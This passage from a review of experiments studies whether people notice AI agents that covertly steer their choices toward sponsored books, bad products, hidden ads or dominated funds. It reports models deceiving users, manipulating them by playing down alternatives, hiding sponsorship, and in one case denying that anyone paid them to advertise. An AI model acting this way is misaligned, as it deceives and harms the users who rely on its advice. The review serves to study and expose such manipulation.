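The researchers then worked with an online grocer and improved its digital presenters step by step. Letting them answer viewers' questions in real time increased the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. Realistic voices and faces helped less. Answering questions was the only change that made the digital presenters perform as well as human ones.

### Why the results conflict

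These experiments suggest that people doubt a machine's competence more than a human's, but worry less about its motives. Customers in *Machines vs. Humans* doubted that the chatbot knew or cared enough, and that result doesn't depend on what they thought it stood to gain. Hwang and colleagues' participants faced an obvious sales attempt, so their concern was the seller's motives.

The kind of product affects this balance. Mazzù, De Angelis and colleagues report in *AI vs. Humans* that consumers prefer AI recommendations for search products, whose qualities they can check before buying, but still favour well-qualified human experts for experience products, which they have to try. A laptop is mostly a search product, since its weight, price and memory are on the label. Doubts about machines' competence should also fade as the software improves, while their advantage on motives would remain.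 In an investment experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot was already better at steering people's choices than humans who were paid to do it.

A countdown timer shows that someone wants a quick sale, but doesn't identify who profits. People seem to blame the salesperson if there is one, but not a machine, because they don't think it wants anything. When they are told that the AI exists to make money, they no longer have to guess who profits. They also learn something new, whereas they already assumed that a salesperson wanted to make money. This would explain how an AI can do better than a human under sales pressure and worse when its profit motive is explicit.

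The livestream experiment fits this less well. The avatar's advantage was largest on the account that worked on commission, where the financial interest was most visible. Perhaps viewers found it more natural to blame a human presenter than an avatar for wanting the commission. If so, disclosing a payment may do little unless people connect it with the agent they are dealing with.

It also matters whether people see the machine as a tool or as the firm's representative, and the operator has considerable control over this. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes a field study in which shoppers bought more, and were more satisfied with their decisions, when the store presented its AI as offering help rather than taking over. They also felt more autonomous when they used it on their own phones than on the store's devices. The researchers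 recommend this approach as better for both businesses and buyers, which may be true when the advice is good. But an operator that takes commissions has just as much reason to present its assistant as a helpful tool, on the shopper's own phone and without a visible logo.

Making the machine more humanlike has mixed effects. In De Cicco and colleagues' experiments, a sociable chatbot kept people's trust, and in Lefkeli and colleagues', human features reduced the damage. However, *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (Lee and Yi, 2025) found across five experiments that people thought humanlike service robots less sincere when the robots were trying to persuade them. People may be more likely to suspect a humanlike robot of having a sales motive. An operator that wants to steer people might therefore do best with a friendly assistant that never appears to be selling.

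Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. People can find a message credible and still not want the product, or buy it from a company they now trust less. The avatar in the livestream experiment drew less suspicion than the human presenter, while the digital presenters at the fashion retailer hardly increased sales. These results are consistent, because a presenter that viewers don't suspect can still be dull or unable to answer a question about sizes.

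Most of these experiments don't cover the laptop shopper's situation, because nobody is pressuring her. She asked a question and got a warm, factual answer, which is how assistants usually behave. Tannenbaum searched the first replies to 56 people who had clearly said they were buying something, and found no phrases such as "add to cart". When there was this little pressure, the livestream experiment found no difference between human and machine, and the 2022 thesis found that people believed the human more. The evidence that people suspect machines less comes from pushy selling. It suggests that if the shopper later sees something that ought to make her suspicious, she may be slower to hold it against the assistant, but it doesn't show that she would be less suspicious of a quiet recommendation from an assistant than of the same one from a person.

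### What staged sales pitches cannot show

Many of these studies put people in an imagined or simulated sales situation and ask for ratings. The avatar and the human read from the same script so that the experiment can isolate the effect of believing that a seller is a machine. A real agent has no such script, so it can ask what the shopper needs, answer her objections and change its approach if she hesitates. The grocer's results suggest that adapting to the shopper in this way matters more than looks or voice, so an experiment with a fixed script may seriously underestimate what an agent can do.

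Asking participants about persuasion can create the suspicion that the questions are meant to measure. People who have just watched a clip about a cup may not have thought about the presenter's aims until a questionnaire asks how hard the presenter was trying to persuade them. Campbell and Kirmani argue that a motive has to come to mind before people defend themselves, and here the question brings it to mind. People outside the laboratory aren't asked, so they may be less alert than participants' ratings imply. *AI vs. Human Streamers* points out that participants may also play down their doubts about AI to seem open to new technology, which would exaggerate the machine's advantage.

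People in a simulation also have little to lose. They spend no money, the product is often cheap or invented, and they meet the seller once for a minute or less. Some of the machine's advantage may come from novelty and wear off as people learn what AI sellers are for. The advantage could also grow if someone has relied on the same assistant for a year and found it useful. Experiments with a single meeting can't show which will happen. In Main's thesis, real shoppers paid less attention to the timing of a compliment than people who only read about one, which is a more general reason for caution.

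The most important gap is that these experiments don't show whether the trust was deserved. A less suspicious shopper benefits from good advice because she takes it without having to check, and she is worse off only if the agent steers her towards something that doesn't suit her. Neither credibility ratings nor sales figures can distinguish these cases, because a chatbot that sells four times as much as a new employee may be giving better advice or applying more pressure.

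## A shopping experiment with secretly sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to the laptop shopper's situation. Participants told an unscripted AI agent what they felt like reading, the agent recommended real books, and each participant picked one to keep. The researchers had secretly chosen some of the books to promote, so they could count how often people picked a promoted book and ask whether participants had noticed anything.

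### How the experiment worked

The 2,012 participants lived in the US and read eBooks at least one or two days a week. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had agreed to join studies that might deceive them. About three-quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week.

The catalogue held 5,495 popular Kindle titles priced between $3 and $10. When a participant asked for something, such as a novel set in the Second World War, the software found the closest matches and randomly marked 20% of them as sponsored. No publisher paid for this. Because the choice was random, sponsored books were on average as good as the others and suited the request just as well. If people chose them much more than 20% of the time, the cause had to be the way the system presented them.

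One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time. In the neutral chat, the sponsored book came first, but the chatbot had instructions to ignore the sponsorship, and every book kept its catalogue description. In the persuading chat, the chatbot wrote its own description of each book and had instructions to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored one and never mention that it was sponsored.

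A few weeks later, the researchers added two more versions of the persuading chat. One included a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label next to those products. In the other, the covert chat, the model had to avoid raising suspicion and keep its descriptions similar in length. The original persuading chat also hid the sponsorship, but it didn't limit how hard the model could push the sponsored products.

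Each person in a chat group got one of five leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. In both versions that hid the sponsorship, the instructions told the model that participants had consented to being deceived. The experiment therefore shows what these models can do when given that assurance, which a dishonest operator could also give, but not whether they would deceive customers without it.

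### What people chose

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy among those who reported bias | Detection accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chat with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Covert chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

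The search page's 22.4% for sponsored books is close enough to 20% that the difference could easily be chance. The neutral chat's 26.8% is reliably above 20%, probably because the sponsored book always came first. But the gap between the chat and the search page is also small enough to be chance, so replacing a search page with a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the figure 34 points above the neutral chat's.

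The covert chat lost about 20 of those points by being subtle, but participants still chose sponsored books about 14 points more often with it than with the neutral chat.

The figure was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning. Salvi and colleagues had predicted a drop, but this one was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the label and warning could still be moderately useful. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the two groups took part in different months and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

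More than half of the people who had received a warning still chose a book the chatbot was promoting. Unlike the recommendations in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the chatbot's carried no information about which book would suit them, because sponsorship was random. But participants didn't know that, and might reasonably have assumed that publishers promote their better books. Some may also have understood the label and not minded, especially since the book was free.

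The five models did not differ significantly in any group, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that this generation of models as a whole can persuade shoppers. That seems right for open persuasion, since even the weakest model, GPT-5.2, reached 47.6%. The evidence for covert persuasion is more mixed. Gemini 3 Pro reached 50.6%, but DeepSeek v3.2 reached only 28.7%, compared with 25.9% in the neutral chat, so it may have steered hardly anyone. With only about 80 people for each model in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

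### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and ticked the ones they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, so someone who ticked two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who said no scored zero. Detection accuracy is the average of these scores.

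The overall figure therefore combines how many people reported bias with how well they identified the promoted books, rather than simply counting the people who caught the chatbot. In the persuading chat, 22.3% reported bias and scored 80.1% on average, which gives 17.9% overall. Most of the failures came from people who didn't report bias. Those who did usually knew which book the chatbot was pushing, even in the covert chat, where they scored 68.0%. Ticking books at random would have scored about 20%.

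About one person in ten also reported bias on the search page and in the neutral chat, where their ticks were not much better than guesses. Some people apparently say yes to a question about bias on very little evidence. The 14.6% who said yes in the covert chat are too few to distinguish from this background level.

Participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether there had been an attempt to influence them, and used a list to identify the products it favoured. Neither question covered who stood to gain or whether the recommendation had changed the participant's choice. The word "bias" is also a problem, because someone might notice one gushing description and put it down to enthusiasm rather than bias.

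In the labelled chat, about 60% of people reported no bias, even though they had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants didn't connect the labels with the chatbot's advice. But participants may also have recognised the promotion and not considered it bias because it was openly labelled. In that case, 35.1% is a poor measure of how many people were aware of the promotion. The questionnaire could also overstate awareness by making people suspicious.

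### How the models did it

To see which tactics the models used, the researchers listed eleven, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three newer AI models then checked the descriptions from all three kinds of persuasive chat for each tactic. A tactic counted only if all three models agreed, and their answers closely matched those of two human coders on a sample of 75 descriptions.

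In the original persuading chat, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing the others. They also linked sponsored books to the participant's tastes 65 points more often. Claims about a book's reception that could not be checked against the catalogue were 43 points more common for sponsored books. Claims that the catalogue showed to be false were only 3 points more common, so someone checking the descriptions against it would have caught very little.

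Meanwhile, the models undersold the alternatives. They attached caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books. The researchers give the example "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow". The models also gave the alternatives flat descriptions, with no reason to be interested, 42 percentage points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

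The covert models kept much of the hedging, which was still 38 points more common for the alternatives. They personalised about half as much, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank to 8 points. Despite the instruction about length, their descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer. The models used nearly the same tactics in the labelled chat as in the unlabelled one, and occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

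Hedging had the strongest link with what people chose. When the model hedged about every alternative but never about the sponsored book, people were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for personalisation. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. This would help explain why so few people noticed, because a caveat about a rival book looks like honest advice.

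These links are only correlations, however. The researchers randomly assigned people to a kind of chat, but the models' tactics depended on how each conversation went. Suppose someone asks for a cheerful romance, and the sponsored book is the only cheerful one of the five. She reads the model's truthful warnings that the other four are sad and picks the sponsored book, as she would have done without the warnings. Cases like this would link hedging to sponsored choices even if hedging had no effect.

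Almost every sponsored book also received praise, so there were few conversations without it for comparison. Praise could have a large effect on users' choices that this analysis would miss. To find out, researchers would have to instruct some models only to praise and others only to hedge.

### How many people the chatbot moved without their reporting it

The published percentages are enough to work out a minimum number of people the chatbot steered without their noticing, although Salvi and colleagues don't do this calculation. The detection scores alone don't show the actual number, because some people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, and some may have noticed the bias and picked one regardless.

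In the persuading chat, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias. Even if everyone who reported bias also chose a sponsored book, that leaves

61.2 − 22.3 = 38.9%

who chose one and reported nothing. Some of these people would have chosen a sponsored book without any persuasion, and the neutral chat suggests that 26.8% of participants would have. Even if all of those are among the 38.9%, there remain

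38.9 − 26.8 = 12.1%

So the persuasion led at least about one in eight people to choose a sponsored book without reporting any bias. Allowing for sampling error, this minimum could be as low as about 2%, but it is probably not zero.

The true figure is probably well above the minimum, because the minimum assumes that the chatbot had moved everyone who reported bias. If the people it moved were no more or less likely than others to report bias, the figure would be about 27% (34.4% moved, of whom 77.7% reported nothing).

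The same sum for the covert chat gives

40.7 − 14.6 − 26.8 = −0.7%

Because the minimum is negative, it doesn't show that the covert chatbot moved anyone without their noticing. The chatbot moved about 13.9% of people on balance, and 14.6% reported bias, so in principle everyone it moved could have noticed.

But this would require the chatbot to have persuaded nearly everyone who reported bias, which is hard to believe. In the neutral chat, 10.7% of people reported bias even though the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone. A similar share of the covert group would probably have reported bias whatever the chatbot wrote, and there is no reason to think it persuaded all of them. People who notice bias may also be less inclined to follow the recommendation. If reporting bias and being persuaded were unrelated, the covert chatbot would have persuaded about 12% of people without their reporting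 bias.

Under a stricter definition of noticing, the minimum share of people swayed without noticing is positive here as well. Anyone who ticked only sponsored books scored 100%, and the average score was 9.5%, so at most 9.5% of people can have done this. The covert chatbot therefore swayed at least 4.4% of people who failed to pick out exactly what it was promoting. With samples of this size, though, a number that small could be due to chance.

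### Whether the steering harmed anyone

The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, but a shopper might still lose out if the chatbot talked her out of the book that suited her best and into a random one of the five.

Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their choices by offering them $1 in place of the book. On the search page, 33.1% kept the book, compared with 30.3% in the neutral chat and between 37.6% and 38.7% in the three persuading chats. None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers argue that if the models had only pressured people into their choices, many would have taken the money, so the models must have produced conviction. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which simulates shopping agents, interprets the result as showing only that the share of people who kept the book did not decline significantly.

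Keeping the book may show only that the sales pitch worked, because people made this choice before they had read it and soon after a model had praised it highly. A seller would also want buyers to feel convinced whether or not the product deserved it.

The $1 offer is also a crude measure. Nearly two-thirds of participants took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Suppose a participant valued the book she would have chosen herself at 80 cents and the sponsored one at 20 cents. She would take the dollar in either case, so the test would miss the 60 cents in value she lost by being steered.

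The persuading chats also differed from the neutral one in who wrote the descriptions. A description tailored to the reader might make any book more appealing to her, which could hide a loss caused by steering. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that described all five books with equal care, which would have been a fairer comparison.

Participants' own ratings don't show any harm either. Every group was about equally confident that the book was a good fit, at around 3.8 out of 5. All the chat groups rated the experience better than the group that used the search page, so the chatbot could steer people and still leave them pleased with the experience. It's unknown whether participants would have enjoyed the books, because a logistical problem prevented the researchers from sending them, and participants were paid the price of the book instead. The problem came to light only after the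 experiment, so it can't have affected anyone's choices.

The researchers then told everyone what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and offered the dollar again. In each of the persuasive chats, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. In the original one, 26 people switched from the book to the money and 5 switched the other way. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

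Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to a reaction against manipulation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share also fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, where the model hadn't tried to persuade anyone. The additional drop of about 2 points in the persuading chats could be chance. The choices of people who didn't switch are also hard to interpret, because the model's glowing description may still have influenced them after they learned the book was sponsored, or they may have wanted to stand by a decision they had made a few minutes earlier.

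The experiment thus offers little evidence that the steering hurt these participants, but it was unlikely to hurt them much, because every book came from a list of readers' favourites and the stakes were a few dollars. A real sponsor might pay to promote whatever has the highest profit margin or isn't selling. The models steered people to sponsored books that were no better than the others, which suggests that they could also steer people to somewhat worse ones. Because sponsorship was random, the experiment can't show how much worse a sponsored book could be before people stopped following the recommendation, which is what matters most for the laptop shopper.

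Salvi and colleagues expect that a real advertiser could do even better by matching sponsored products to each user's preferences. This would also make the steering less harmful, at least if the products suited people. The experiment may have made persuasion easier than it is in real shopping, because it asked participants not to look the books up online. Someone buying a $900 laptop would probably read reviews first.

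### How far trust explains the result

The experiment wasn't designed to test whether people trust chatbots too much. The researchers asked beforehand about participants' attitudes to AI, which were mildly favourable, averaging 3.52 out of 5. But they did not give some participants more reason than others to trust the chatbot, and each person used it only once, in a session that typically took about 11 minutes. Salvi and colleagues say that repeated use could strengthen the effect as trust builds, or weaken it as people grow sceptical.

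The neutral chat beat the search page by only 4.4 points, which could be chance, even though the chatbot put the sponsored book first. If simply talking to an assistant made people trust its recommendations, there should have been a clearer difference, since someone who trusted the chatbot's judgement might well have taken the first book as the best one. The instruction to persuade, and the one-sided descriptions that followed from it, were what mattered.

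Trust may still have made those descriptions more effective. People expect a publisher's blurb to sell the book, but they may read a chatbot's description as advice, much as Heckman and Wobbrock feared shoppers would do with puffery. Researchers could test this by putting the same descriptions on an ordinary search page. If nearly as many people then chose the sponsored books, skilful sales copy, rather than trust in the chatbot, would explain most of the effect. If far fewer did, that would be good evidence that trust had contributed, although the chatbot's ability to answer follow-up questions might account for some of the difference.

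The setting could have raised or lowered participants' trust. Participants had less reason to be suspicious than on a bookshop's website, because an assistant in a research study has nothing obvious to sell. But they had also signed up for studies that might deceive them, which should have made them more alert than the average shopper.

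## Other experiments in which an agent steers users covertly

The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent can also talk people into options designed to be bad.

### Steering people towards bad options

The 233 participants each role-played someone with three decisions to make. About half had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The rest faced emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work.

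Each decision came with four options, only one of them good. For the shoppers, the bad options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that eventually pushed the total over budget. For the emotional problems, the bad options were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options out of 10, discussed them with an agent for at least ten turns, and then rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. One had instructions to give unbiased help. The other two secretly tried to steer participants towards one of the bad options. According to their instructions, they would earn 100 points for that option, 50 for another bad one and nothing for the good one. One of these two also had a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery and false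 urgency.

| Decision | Agent | Moved to a bad option | Moved towards the good option | Mentioned a possible hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Shopping | Hidden target | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Shopping | Hidden target and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional | Hidden target | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
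| Emotional | Hidden target and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.8% |

The last column counts people and the two before it count decisions, including moves from one bad option to another. The main statistical tests don't account for each person making three decisions, so they make the results look more precise than they are. A further analysis that does account for this still finds a clear effect.

So an agent can steer people to worse options, at least when they start without a strong view. Before the conversation, shoppers rated the good option only slightly above the agent's target, at about 6.4 versus 5.7. The products were also invented and had no brand names, so nobody could look them up.

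The list of tactics made no clear difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people. However, even the agent without the list had instructions to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what a hidden objective alone would do.

The researchers asked participants for their overall impressions and counted the comments that mentioned something like an ulterior motive. They never asked directly whether participants had noticed any manipulation. Among shoppers, 5 of 38 made such a comment about the agent without the tactics, and 11 of 38 did about the agent with them. The difference could be due to chance, but the tactics may have made the agent more conspicuous without making it more effective.

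Most participants also found the manipulative agents helpful. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but finding an agent helpful doesn't imply being unaware that it is manipulative, since a shopper can find a salesperson helpful while knowing that the salesperson earns a commission.

### Advertisements in answers to other questions

The laptop shopper knows she is shopping, but in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues slipped product mentions into conversations that weren't about shopping. The final version of the paper was published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*.

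Researchers told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour using the chatbot for tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter. One group used an ordinary chatbot. For a second group, the software picked a product related to the topic, and the chatbot was instructed to mention it "subtly and smoothly" in a positive light, add a link and tailor the pitch to the user. A third group got the same advertising with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

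Participants first rated the chatbot's qualities, then said whether it had mentioned any products or brands and whether they had noticed a "sponsored" button. The survey asked only afterwards whether they felt the chatbot had been advertising to them or trying to manipulate them.

In the groups with advertising, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. One participant assumed the chatbot named two online learning companies because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without it, although an AI judge scored the advertising version lower on a standard set of test questions.

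In a later article for general readers, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin write that half the participants who received labelled advertising did not notice advertising language in the answers. That figure seems to come from the question about the "sponsored" button. Someone could miss a small link in the corner and still recognise a sales pitch in the text, so the figure is a better measure of how many people saw the label than of how many noticed the advertising language.

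The article also describes the advertising as influencing people's choices about products, but participants had no product to choose. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they said the chatbot had changed their approach to a task or their mind about anything. The experiment is good evidence that people can see a brand without suspecting a sponsor, but much weaker evidence that the advertising influenced them.

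### An agent that someone else has taken over

In a 2026 experiment, 303 people each did three tasks with an AI agent that an attacker had compromised. The tasks were everyday and professional ones, such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report. The researchers then asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. When the only warning people got was a general disclaimer at the start, only 8.6% noticed anything, even counting those who answered "unsure".

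An alert that interrupted the task raised this to 25.0%. People were also somewhat more likely to notice a problem in tasks they considered more serious. Many of those who missed it were concentrating on the work, and one said they were "more focused on solving problems". This fits Campbell and Kirmani's account, in which people need spare mental capacity to think about motives.

The researchers emphasize that technical experts noticed less often than other people (6.8% against 9.6%). But only about five experts and eleven others noticed, so the difference could easily be chance.

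Most of these tasks involved no seller, and the company that supplied the agent was also a victim, so the result is mainly about users failing to notice faulty work rather than a sponsor's influence. Faulty work is often easier to catch. Someone who rereads the candidates' applications can see that the agent's ranking is wrong, but the laptop shopper could check every fact she was given and find no errors.

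### Shifts in opinion

An agent can also steer people while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

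The survey result matters more, because a writer in a hurry might accept a suggestion she doesn't agree with. It also raises the possibility, absent with the laptop, that someone who accepts a suggested sentence will come to regard it as her own view, since people often work out what they think by writing. She could notice that the suggestions lean one way and still believe she had reached her conclusion independently.

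Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, studied openly argumentative messages instead. They measured how much 602 people's attitudes changed after reading deceptive arguments written by language models on subjects such as whether shops should sell cultured meat. The arguments changed attitudes more when they contradicted what the reader already believed, perhaps partly because readers who already agreed had less room to move further in that direction. People who knew little about the topic were also easier to sway.

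A smaller study in the same paper gives some idea of whether readers detected the deception, which attitude change alone doesn't show. Ten people said what they were thinking as they read the arguments. Some distrusted particular details, such as the statistics, and were persuaded anyway because the overall story seemed plausible.

### Missing the attempt and missing the effect

Those readers noticed that something was wrong with the message and still changed their minds. By contrast, some of Tang and colleagues' participants readily said that the chatbot had influenced them, and even that they had "outsourced" their decisions to it, but did not realise that it was promoting anything.

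Asking users whether a chatbot influenced them therefore can't replace asking whether it was biased, or vice versa. Someone who is pleased with the chatbot's meal plan will say it influenced her, even if she noticed no bias. Someone who spotted the bias will say the chatbot was biased, even if she believes, perhaps wrongly, that she ignored it.

Sabour and colleagues' ratings suggest that people also miss the effect because a neutral agent changes their minds almost as often. Participants rated every option before and after the conversation, which gave them a better chance than most shoppers of noticing that their preferences had changed. Preferences moved in one direction or the other in 60.0% of shopping decisions with the neutral agent and 66.7% with the agent that had only a hidden target. The large difference was in the direction of the change, which a participant couldn't have used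 as a clue without already knowing which option was good.

A good test would ask people to estimate how much an agent had influenced their choices, then compare their estimates with the measured difference between a group with a steering agent and a group with a neutral one. If the steered group chose the sponsor's laptop 30 percentage points more often but thought the agent had made almost no difference, they would have failed to notice its effect, even if they had noticed it trying to steer them.

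### How a question about bias changes the answer

As in the livestream experiments, the questions themselves may have made people suspicious. Tang and colleagues' participants mostly began to see the advertising negatively once they reached the survey questions about products and advertisements. These questions may have helped them recognise what had happened, or may have made an innocent mention of a brand look sinister.

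One remedy is to put the same question to people who met an honest agent. Suppose a share *f* of them say that they noticed bias, although there was none. If a share *d* of the steered group really noticed, and the rest say yes as often as the honest agent's users do, then the share of the steered group who say yes is

y = d + (1 − d) × f

which gives

d = (y − f) / (1 − f)

In the book-shopping experiment, 22.3% of people reported bias in the persuading chat and 10.7% in the neutral one. If people who noticed nothing reported bias at the same rate in both chats, the share who really noticed would be about 13%. But an enthusiastic chatbot might also change how readily people guess, so this is only an estimate. In the compromised-agent experiment, everyone had a compromised agent, so the false-alarm rate is unknown and the share who really noticed could be lower than 8.6%.

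Sabour and colleagues avoided the problem by not asking participants about hidden motives. Only one of the 79 people who used a neutral agent mentioned one, so this method produces few false alarms. But it misses anyone who was suspicious and wrote about something else, so the 13.2% and 28.9% of shoppers who mentioned the agent's motives may understate how many had doubts.

Users' behavior during the conversation also provides evidence, and no questionnaire can have prompted it. Roughly 18 of Tang and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot about the advertising during their conversations. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a company it had mentioned three times. Another asked if anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. Users who notice something odd may well ask the assistant first, and they could stop being suspicious if it denies having a sponsor. Counting such questions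 misses people who notice but don't ask.

### Trusting a researcher's chatbot

As in the book-shopping experiment, participants may have trusted the chatbot more than they would in a shop, especially if they assumed a university had checked it. Tang and colleagues' cover story about personality gave people something else to pay attention to. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, participants lost nothing by making a wrong decision, while the top 10% could earn a bonus for the quality of their conversations and for finishing on time. The bonus rewarded people for engaging with the agent, and perhaps for going along with it.

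The participants may also have been warier than ordinary shoppers. Experimental economists have a strong norm against deceiving participants, as Collins (2025) explains in *The AI that wasn't*, and one important reason is that they worry participants will suspect deception.

It isn't clear which tendency is stronger. Researchers could find out by giving everyone the same agent and instructions, but telling some people that a university runs it and others that a retailer does. If the agent steered far fewer of the people who thought a retailer ran it, the danger from retailers' agents would be smaller than these experiments suggest. The experiments might still be a fair guide to general-purpose assistants, which many people also don't think of as selling anything.

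### Whether more trust makes steering easier

None of these experiments randomly varied how much reason people had to trust an agent and then measured how far it could steer them. Several measured people's existing trust. In Sabour and colleagues' analysis, people who trusted AI more made slightly worse shopping decisions, but the link wasn't statistically significant, and there was no sign of a link for emotional problems. In the compromised-agent experiment, people who noticed a problem had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't, averaging 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96. Lower trust may have made them check more carefully. But people who are careful by nature may both trust AI less and check more, in which case raising their trust might not change how much they notice.

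*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) let trust develop over a longer period. Participants exchanged messages for seven days with partners who then asked them to install an app. They came to trust an AI partner more than a human one following the same instructions. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, participants were good at identifying which partner was the AI. Either they had already known and trusted it anyway, or they first thought about it properly when asked. Because the experiment varied whether the partner was an AI or a human, any difference in how many people installed the app could be due to the AI's way of writing rather than to trust.

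*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is the one experiment that varied trust, and it used AI customers whose initial level of trust the researchers set. The AI agents lied about equally often at every level of trust, roughly a quarter of the time without instructions to deceive and 69% of the time with them. But customers who started out more trusting were less likely to detect a lie, and lies to them were more likely to succeed. They also lost more trust by the end.

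The economic models predict this result, but as the researchers caution, it is weak evidence about how people behave. A language model that plays a trusting customer may only be reproducing the common belief that trusting people check less.

A direct test with people would be fairly simple. Researchers could give half the participants a week of good advice from an assistant and the other half no previous contact with it. The assistant would then steer some people in each half and advise the others honestly. Researchers would need to record what participants chose and whether they looked up reviews. They would need the honestly advised groups for comparison because people who trust an assistant more will probably follow its good advice more often too.

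## Experiments on labels, warnings and experience

A user who trusts an assistant may start checking its advice again if she sees who pays for it, gets a warning about a sales pitch, or catches the assistant in a mistake. In the book-shopping experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning made no clear difference. But the sponsored books were as good as the others, so people who ignored the label may have lost nothing. An experiment with investment funds is more revealing, because one of the two funds was certain to pay less.

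### A fund that pays less whatever happens

In April and May 2026, Greubel and colleagues gave online participants 100 units of play money in each of six periods. Each participant first decided how much of the 100 to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. The participant then saw the fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same invented share index. Provider A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

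This looks like a trade-off, but it isn't one once the investor has fixed the payment. If she pays in x units each period, her final payout is proportional to

(x − 2) × 0.91 with Provider A

(x − 6) × 0.97 with Provider B

For someone who invests all 100 units, these come to 89.18 with Provider A and 91.18 with Provider B. Changes in the index multiply both numbers equally, so she always gets about 2.2% less from Provider A. Provider B is the worse choice for anyone who invests 66 units or less. In each case, the worse provider is a dominated option, meaning it is worse than an available alternative in at least one respect and better in none.

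An experiment can show harm when people are steered towards a dominated fund, because that fund is the wrong choice whatever their attitude to risk or opinion about the market. It can't show harm in the same way with a randomly sponsored book, because a reader steered towards the book might like it best, and only she can judge that.

Under the payout formula, choosing the worse provider always cost an investor money, but at most about 9 pence on average, so few people had much reason to calculate the difference. Real fund fees matter far more because the losses compound over decades.

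Without advice, 63.7% of 300 investors chose the better fund. Another 1,200 first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It had instructions to steer them subtly towards one provider, picked at random, and never to admit this. Half of these investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant playing the bank would get a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. A further 600 investors took advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider, and 200 took it from people who said they worked as financial advisers. The investors with human advisers also knew that a bonus depended on their choice.

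| Source of advice | Investors knew of a financial interest | Correct choices when it promoted the better fund | Correct choices when it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | Yes | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid participant | Yes | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | Yes | 82.2% | 38.4% |

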